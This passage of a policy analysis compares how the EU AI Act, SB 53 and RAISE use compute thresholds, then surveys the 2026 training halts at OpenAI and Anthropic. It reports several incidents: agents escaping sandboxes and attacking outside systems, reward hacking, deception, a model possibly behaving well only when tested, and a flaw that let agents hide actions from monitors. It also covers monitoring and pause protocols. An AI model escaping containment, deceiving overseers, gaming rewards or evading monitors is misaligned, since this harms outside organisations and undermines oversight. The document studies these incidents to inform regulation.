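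However, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model in knowledge distillation. A developer could train a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP, distil a student from it with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and report the student as below the threshold. Dalrymple's rule would count the teacher's compute too. The Commission also leaves out experiments that lead to more efficient training methods. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure one model, but the total for an unusually efficient run then excludes the research behind it.

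The count is also imprecise, because a provider may use any method it believes to be accurate to within 30 per cent of its estimate. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith, the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly over the threshold.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning at 15 per cent. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as forward-looking. Someone who fine-tuned an open model on biology could give it a dangerous skill with very little compute, and would normally take on none of a model provider's duties.

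### Notice, rebuttal and reassessment

*Article 52* gives a provider up to two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the notice is due within two weeks. If it is below, the provider must keep checking the total during training and afterwards. The provider can start training without waiting for an answer, because the notice is not a licence application.

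On a literal reading, a provider would also have to notify the Commission when a small run unexpectedly produces high-impact capabilities. The duty is narrower under the guidelines. Until the Commission adopts further criteria, a provider must notify it only after passing the compute threshold or making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer that finds a frontier-level ability in a model of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore rely on the guidelines and not notify the Commission. This is probably the easiest weakness to fix, because the Commission could add a list of test results that require a notice.

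A provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally doesn't present systemic risks. It has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Weak benchmark results can support the argument, but safeguards can't, because the Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated as having systemic risk must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so outsiders should normally be able to see which models it has designated.

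### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a type of EU law it adopts under powers granted by earlier legislation. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for doing so, and *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, describes 10²⁵ as an initial threshold that should change over time. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026.

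A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can achieve about 32 per cent more with the same compute after three months, and twice as much at the 16-fold rate. The Commission has to draft the act and consult experts before the three months begin, so a new threshold is likely to be somewhat out of date when it takes effect.

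A new threshold might not be lower. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the change is meant to reflect the state of the art. If companies train their most advanced models with ever more compute, the Commission could reasonably raise the threshold to avoid burdening developers who are no longer near the frontier. More of the models with a given dangerous ability would then fall below the threshold, and the Commission could reach them only by examining them one at a time.

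### Whether the Commission can stop a run

The Commission takes the view that a model's lifecycle under the Act begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and that the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from then on. If the lifecycle began only when the model went on sale, the Act would be nearly useless against a run in progress. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also evaluate models before their release.

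A developer could dispute this. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and its duties apply to providers that place models on the market. A company that hasn't decided whether to sell a half-trained model might argue that the Act doesn't cover the model yet. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

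The Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, which narrows this loophole. This applies when a company uses the model in a process that is essential to a service it provides to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A company that ran its customer support on an unreleased model would probably be covered, while one that used the model only to speed up its own research would have a better argument that it wasn't.

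Even if the Act applies during training, the Commission's powers mostly concern information and sales. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can evaluate a model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do this to check a provider's compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a model already classified as posing systemic risk.

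The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for this access, allows evaluators the same access as the company's own employees, including to the parameters and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logging so that the company can't record how the evaluators used the model. A developer that doesn't see the evaluators' questions will find it harder to train the next version to underperform on them.

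Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a provider to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The article contains no express power to halt training.

A lawyer for the Commission might argue that pausing a run is one way to reduce a risk, and that the duty to reduce risks starts with pre-training. A company would answer that the article lists the most drastic measures, all of which concern the market, and that lawmakers would surely have mentioned stopping training if they had wanted the Commission to be able to do it. The company's reading seems more natural, but the wording allows both.

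The procedural regulation provides a faster route. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The regulation's only example is keeping a model off the market, but it allows other measures, so the Commission might also try to suspend training. The Commission would first need prima facie evidence that the provider had infringed the Act, and having a dangerous capability isn't an infringement. A provider that tested the checkpoint, secured it and continued training might be complying fully. A company could also challenge the order in court, because the regulation is based on powers to arrange evaluations and fining procedures, which may not cover stopping research.

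The Commission would have a better case against a company that has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Signatories undertake to continue developing a model with systemic risk only if they judge the risk acceptable, using criteria from their own safety frameworks. If a company judged the risk unacceptable and carried on training, the Commission could use that as evidence of an infringement. This is the most plausible way to stop a run under the Act, but it depends on the company first reaching a conclusion that goes against its own interests.

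Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. Before any fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days. A fine would almost certainly come too late to stop such a run, though the prospect of one might persuade the company to pause.

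### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission could designate models from August 2025 but could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. It says it prefers to start with informal compliance discussions with providers, and plans to use formal powers where these are insufficient.

The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one group of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

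At least some of the safety requests followed the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. In one incident, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. An obvious reason for doubt, when something goes wrong during testing, is that the Act excludes research done before a model reaches the market.

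If the answers to these requests are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the models. It isn't clear whether the Commission has designated any model below 10²⁵ FLOP or received an alert from the scientific panel, so the part of the Act that matters most for a small but dangerous model may be untested.

### California's gate

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that was trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, as well as the earlier training of any existing model the developer builds on. The law has no alternative test based on capability, so a model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations isn't a frontier model, even if it can do everything a larger one can.

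Above the gate, capability matters a great deal. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One of the listed ways a model might cause a catastrophe is by giving someone expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The developer must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. In this respect California covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU does.

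SB 53 lets the company choose the capability threshold and decide what to do when a model crosses it. If the company promises in its framework to halt training at a certain result, continuing past that result breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If it promises only better security, it can continue training. A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The law gives no state official the power to order a halt.

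An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, came closer, as it would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model promptly, including during training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, warning, among other objections, that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ figure. SB 53 places much lighter duties on developers, so the two decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, but his warning about smaller models applies to both gates.

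Changing California's gate takes legislation, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and must prefer definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If efficiency triples each year, a given ability would by then take a third of the compute it took when the department reported.

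### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a gate of 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. That version also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A student model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be covered because its teacher was a frontier model.

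The distillation clause covers only one way to produce a dangerous model below the gate. It wouldn't apply to a developer that reached the same ability with better data or a new algorithm. A regulator would also have to show where the model came from, which is difficult if the developer denies having used a teacher model. Still, the clause makes the gate more sensible and puts little burden on small developers, since few of them would spend $5 million on distillation.

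The 2025 version also prohibited deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is a capability rule of sorts, but it restricts deployment, not training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended approach relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

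### A model of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a company trains a language model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Three-quarters of the way through the run, the company's own tests show that a checkpoint can help someone without biology training make a dangerous pathogen. The run would cost around $8 million by MIRI's estimate for H100 chips, so the developer needn't be one of the largest AI companies.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
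|---|---|---|
| At the start of the run | No notice, because the expected total is below 10²⁵ FLOP | Not a frontier model |
| When the test shows the ability | No clear duty to notify | No duty to report |
| What an official can do | Request information, designate the model, then evaluate it | Nothing under this law |
| After designation | The provider must assess and reduce the risk | No equivalent |
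| Power to halt training | None stated, though the Commission might try interim measures | None |

In Europe, the Commission first has to learn of the dangerous capability. An employee might tell the AI Office, or a member of the scientific panel might hear of the result. If the company plans to sell the model in the EU, the Commission could then ask for its test results and designate it as a systemic-risk model. But the power to investigate systemic risks under Article 92 covers only models that already have that status, so the Commission may have to designate the model before it can run the tests that would best justify the designation. It can evaluate an ordinary model to check compliance, but such a model has few safety duties.

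The company's systemic-risk duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. It must then address the biological danger, perhaps by removing risky material from the training data, securing the checkpoint, or stopping training. If it chooses adequate security and continues training, the Commission has little reason under the Act to object. If it decides not to sell the model in the EU, the Commission loses much of its leverage.

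If a model below the threshold is free and open-source, with its parameters released publicly, its developer doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office. A developer based outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there either. The Commission could still designate the model after its release and ask for a recall, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

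The run uses 8 per cent of the compute needed to reach California's gate, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it, even if the developer is a large company whose other models are covered. The company needn't mention the result in a transparency report, and its published framework needn't cover the model. The state could still prosecute someone who used the model to commit a crime, but only after the harm had occurred.

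If the company had trained the same model less efficiently, with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, both laws would have applied from the start. The more efficient run is just as dangerous and would be cheaper for someone else to repeat, yet it receives less oversight.

### Certainty and its price

The main argument for a gate is that developers can know their duties before they spend any money. It seems unfair to penalise a developer for missing a duty that depended on a test result nobody could predict. Similarly, the Commission argues for using compute to decide which models are general-purpose because many developers have to answer that question, so the test should be simple to check.

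A gate also exempts small developers. On the same cost estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about $100 million of computing time, so nobody crosses California's gate by accident. A university group that trains a model for a few hundred thousand dollars can tell without a lawyer that SB 53 doesn't apply. Officials also have less opportunity to favour one company over another, because the gate doesn't depend on whether a model seems dangerous.

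But the EU's presumption provides much of the same certainty. A provider expecting to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP knows that it must notify the Commission, and under the guidelines a provider below that figure has no duty to guess whether its model might be dangerous enough. Designation adds duties only once the Commission informs the provider, so the Commission can't fine a small developer for not performing them earlier. An official could still impose new duties partway through a project. That could be expensive, but a dangerous biological ability seems to justify it.

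If methods keep improving, developers would still know exactly where the gate was, but it would become a less reliable guide, for them and the public, to which models were dangerous. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 8 × 10²⁴ after about 2.3 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or after 11 months if it improved 16-fold a year. A company could also aim for just below the gate, and the incentive to do so would grow if the duties above it became heavier.

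A state could spare small developers most paperwork without exempting them completely. It could keep the compute gate for safety frameworks and routine reports, but require any developer that finds a listed dangerous capability to tell the authorities, whatever the size of the run. Most small developers would never have anything to report. A developer could avoid this duty by not testing, so an official would also need the power to order a test when there was credible evidence of danger. Stopping the run during the test would require a further power, which neither SB 53 nor the text of Article 93 expressly provides.

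## Company thresholds and the halts of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic

California's SB 53 lets a developer choose its own capability thresholds, so what happens when a model reaches one depends mostly on company policy. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote such policies in 2023, before the state laws or the EU's AI Act existed. They used growth in effective compute to decide when to test a model, and the test results to decide what they could do with it. Both companies have since replaced those testing schedules. In 2026 they halted parts of their work about ten times, and no compute threshold set off any of these halts.

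### Tests scheduled by effective compute

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, even partway through a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version, the company would test at least once for every doubling of effective compute, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Testers would first fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without the company's safeguards.

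Suppose a company last tested a model at an effective compute of 10²⁴ FLOP and is now training one that will reach 10²⁵. The doubling rule requires it to test checkpoints at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the fourfold rule requires it to test only one checkpoint, at 4 × 10²⁴.

Unlike a fixed compute cap, a schedule of this kind keeps working when methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a developer that never uses more FLOP still quadruples its effective compute in about 15 months, and the fourfold rule then requires new tests. If efficiency grows 16-fold each year, the tests are due after six months. However, the developer has to estimate its own efficiency gain, and it will test too late if its estimate is too low.

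A model tested at intervals can also cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic meant to allow for this with a safety buffer, setting its tests so that a model that only just passed would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The next test came after a fourfold increase at most, which left a margin of 1.5 times. A company testing at every doubling could get the same margin from a threefold buffer.

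A margin of 1.5 is thin. Heim and Koessler attribute 5- to 20-fold gains to post-training. A 5-fold gain would use up nearly the whole buffer, and a 20-fold gain would go far beyond it. The tests every three months would help only if the company didn't finish the post-training and start using the model between tests.

Abilities can also appear abruptly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerges fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It infers that a model's risk could change over a threefold increase or less. If so, OpenAI's interval was the wiser one, provided OpenAI could stick to it.

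Both policies could require a halt, but under different conditions from a tripwire. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the three early policies it compared set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards weren't good enough for the risk. A dangerous ability was therefore acceptable as long as the company could contain it. The beta version of OpenAI's policy let the company continue training a model that was too risky to release, up to a second, higher threshold. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked having separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

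### What replaced the schedules

In 2024 Anthropic revised its policy so that six months of post-training gains could accumulate before a full assessment was due. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed much more. It relies on published Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and drops the earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. That exception is likely to apply when a pause matters most, because companies are under the greatest pressure to cut corners when they are closely matched.

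OpenAI now sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal. These definitions don't depend on compute, so an unexpectedly efficient model would meet them as easily as an enormous one.

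The wording leaves room for judgement about what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" one. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors.

OpenAI wrote another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU's AI Act, but it has little to do with training. It applies to models deployed to outsiders and to some used internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. A checkpoint from an unfinished run falls mainly under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite at any time.

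### What stopped in 2026

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. Each task comes with a simulated setting, called an environment. In every case in the table, the company itself decided when to stop and resume.

| Company and date | Cause | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
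| Anthropic, February | Cheating seen during training | Mythos Preview's RL run, which lost three days of training | Not stated | Changed environments |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty environments | Changes to RL environments | About a month | Repair and a new review |
| OpenAI, July | Incident | Use of frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Varied | Case-by-case approval under new controls |
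| OpenAI, July to August | Mainly an incident | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, July to August | Incidents | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for RL | Real-time monitoring and better isolation |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Measured ability | Work on Astra that failed stricter security rules | Varied | Meeting the rules |
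| OpenAI, August | Incident and measured ability | The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Incident | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after a search for weaknesses |
| OpenAI, late September | Behaviour in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | None published |
| Anthropic, November | Precaution | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

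Only the pause of 7 August clearly resulted from a measured ability alone. In most of the others, the company stopped because a model had already done something it shouldn't have.

### OpenAI's sequence

After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly soon and then considered each workload separately. OpenAI placed its review of the incident under the oversight of its board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). Its later announcements don't name the people who decided to stop or resume any particular run.

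Astra, an unreleased model that became GPT-6 Astra, had no part in that incident. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

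The pause covered only internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access, and stronger protection for the model's parameters. The response was therefore closer to Dalrymple's rules than to a tripwire that stops a run regardless of precautions. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new environments.

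OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The cause is somewhat unclear. That announcement attributes the slowdown to both the July incident and the early results on Astra. The company also told reporters that its new safety measures weren't simply a reaction to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the pause followed the incident and was meant to secure the training systems.

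OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. This is a sensible way to gather evidence during a pause, and a treaty could allow it, but someone would have to limit the smaller runs. If those runs produce better training methods, the large run will start from a more advanced position than when it was paused.

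OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it formally declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, its highest level of cyber danger. On 3 September it began a restricted release, with the most advanced cyber abilities available only to a small group of testers. This sequence is consistent with a policy that requires only that the safeguards be good enough. A capability tripwire would have required a halt after the declaration.

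The sequence also illustrates how the burden of proof affects how long training can continue before a pause. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that a treaty require a pause only after a positive finding. Under that rule, training could have continued for those 25 days. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 25 days, twice the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

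### A default of stopping

OpenAI's August rules set a default for when no decision is reached, though on a much smaller scale than a treaty's. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity for every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

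Doubt therefore leads to a pause, whereas under the MIRI draft a run continues if the United States and China can't agree to stop it. The rule is also fast, but even an hour is significant on a large cluster, since 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP in that time, more than the MIRI draft lets anyone use without approval. "Expected to" is also weaker than an automatic shutdown, because a tired engineer with a deadline might be too quick to dismiss an alert as false.

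Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty RL environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training too long. A regime that stops training by default should record who overrode each alert and why, and let an inspector check a sample of those decisions.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds about 20 per cent to the computation used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The rule covers all use of Astra with tools, as well as RL and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

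### The September pause and GPT-6.1

Despite the new rules, there was another incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed RL and internal use of those models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes (sealed-off test computers), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and tightened its network restrictions.

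This is more rigorous than most conditions for restarting a run, because the company tried to defeat its own safeguards first. But OpenAI itself decided that the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

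OpenAI had meanwhile shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. A tripwire that lists only abilities would have missed these problems, but MIRI's looser standard would have caught them because it also covers behaviour.

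OpenAI shelved the release but planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with RL for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. More training may well be the best way to correct such behaviour. A pause order should allow for this, perhaps by letting a developer retrain a paused checkpoint under supervision, as long as the developer doesn't also use the retraining to make the model more capable.

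### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's shortest interruption is the best example of how checkpoints can limit the training lost to a halt. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was reward hacking, or earning rewards in training without doing the task properly. The model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding lots of disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments that had encouraged the reward hacking, and resumed training.

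By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, and in that time flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as broken or cheatable tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer. Unlike the reasons for resuming many of the training runs, these criteria were set before the work began, which makes it harder to declare success early.

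On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had accessed outside systems without authorisation. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August, the cyber tests and most RL had resumed, but some environments remained suspended pending manual review or better monitoring.

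Pausing the tests was reasonable, since the incidents happened during tests. But lower-risk training apparently continued, and a company that doesn't test a model for dangerous cyber abilities during training won't notice if the model develops them. A mandatory regime would need to address this, for example by limiting how much further a developer can train a model while its tests are suspended. The old effective-compute schedules had such a limit, because a company couldn't train past the next multiple of effective compute without testing.

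Anthropic's last halt of the year was the only one to affect pre-training. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Smaller research runs continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

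A delay before training begins avoids the problem of stolen or misused checkpoints, because the model doesn't exist yet, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pre-training begins. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The post also notes that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume.

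### What a test during training can miss

Pauses triggered by tests are only as reliable as the tests, and evaluators can easily fail to bring out everything a model can do. Mowshowitz argues that no team, however skilled, can find everything in a model that the public will after its release, so companies should set their thresholds lower to compensate. The first effective-compute schedules compensated with fine-tuning and a safety buffer.

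Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, but a perfect score can also hide how much more the model can do. Without the newer test and the experts' own trials, OpenAI would have had a weaker basis for its Critical finding.

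Testing before post-training can miss what post-training adds. Anthropic demonstrated this by training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to get a high score. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models didn't behave nearly as badly. The experiment was more about willingness to do harm than ability, and Anthropic chose the environments because they were faulty, so ordinary RL should have a smaller effect. Still, an inspector who had approved the earlier checkpoint would have had no reason to expect the later behaviour.

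Even with regular monitoring, a developer can find such changes late. Anthropic admits that it didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in that model's training, although it has since built better tools. In 2026 it caught the Mythos problem after about three days. At the cluster speed used above, three days of training use roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the largest run the MIRI draft would allow. A treaty with a low cap would need to require tests every few hours on a cluster of that size.

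A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in a simulated version of the July test, with safeguards switched off or set only to observe, and gave them chances to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, and OpenAI attributes it to better alignment training. But a model that recognised the test would also have scored zero, so the tests are better evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol than about Astra.

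Anthropic's incidents involved the reverse mistake. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they may have continued to treat the systems as simulated even after finding signs that they were real. The confusion that makes a model behave too well in an obvious test can therefore make it reckless in a real setting that looks like a test. Anthropic now recommends that evaluators forbid models to use the internet instead of telling them that they have no access.

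Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can't solve without going outside its permitted scope. This should catch a repeat of the same failure, but it will be less useful against a failure nobody has thought of. A regime should therefore let inspectors order a pause based on an incident as well as a test result.

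### From voluntary halts to mandatory ones

The halts of 2026 are good evidence that a developer can interrupt a large training programme and restart it within days or weeks. Both companies stopped some kinds of work while continuing others, and Anthropic reversed part of a run. A government that ordered a two-week pause for tests would require something the leading companies have already done.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped when they agreed it was wise, and they chose what to stop and for how long. But a company might resist an inspector's order to halt its most valuable run if its own staff considered the model safe. The record also includes only halts that the companies disclosed. If either saw a worrying result and continued training without saying so, outsiders may never find out.

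The companies' standards may also be too low. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Amodei has to believe competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, a company that ends a halt once it meets its own criteria is resuming too soon.

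No compute cap was in force, so none of these cases tested one. OpenAI's announcements don't give the training compute for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how a cap at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would have affected it. The cases do suggest that a regime should monitor compute used for RL, testing and internal use, because these made up nearly everything that stopped, and an inspector who counted only pre-training would have seen little of it. The companies halted work because of what models did or could do, so they could have done the same for a model well below any cap.

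The companies now want rules that bind everyone. In September, Amodei called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he wrote that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, its leaders proposed requiring developers to add new safeguards before their systems cross each of a series of intelligence thresholds, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

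Much of a training run would still fall outside Amodei's proposals. He wants companies to assess the risks before each run and again before release, and a regulator that can block the release of a model that proves too dangerous. Anthropic now also waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make later models more capable, though it exempts safety and security research. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

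At its recent pace, the frontier gains about half a point on Epoch AI's index in 14 days, two to three and a half points in 60 to 90 days, and about ten points in the AI Futures Project's nine months. These waits all start after training has finished, so they slow the next model but don't stop the current one.

The companies could most easily improve their own practice by having outside evaluators approve restarts. METR and Redwood had already reviewed some of OpenAI's systems and found weaknesses. If OpenAI had needed their approval before resuming in October, the pause might have lasted a few weeks longer, but outsiders would know whether the repairs worked. The evaluators would need a deadline and a rule for what happens if they miss it. If the pause was over a dangerous ability, the run should stay stopped until they answer.

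## One run followed through each set of rules

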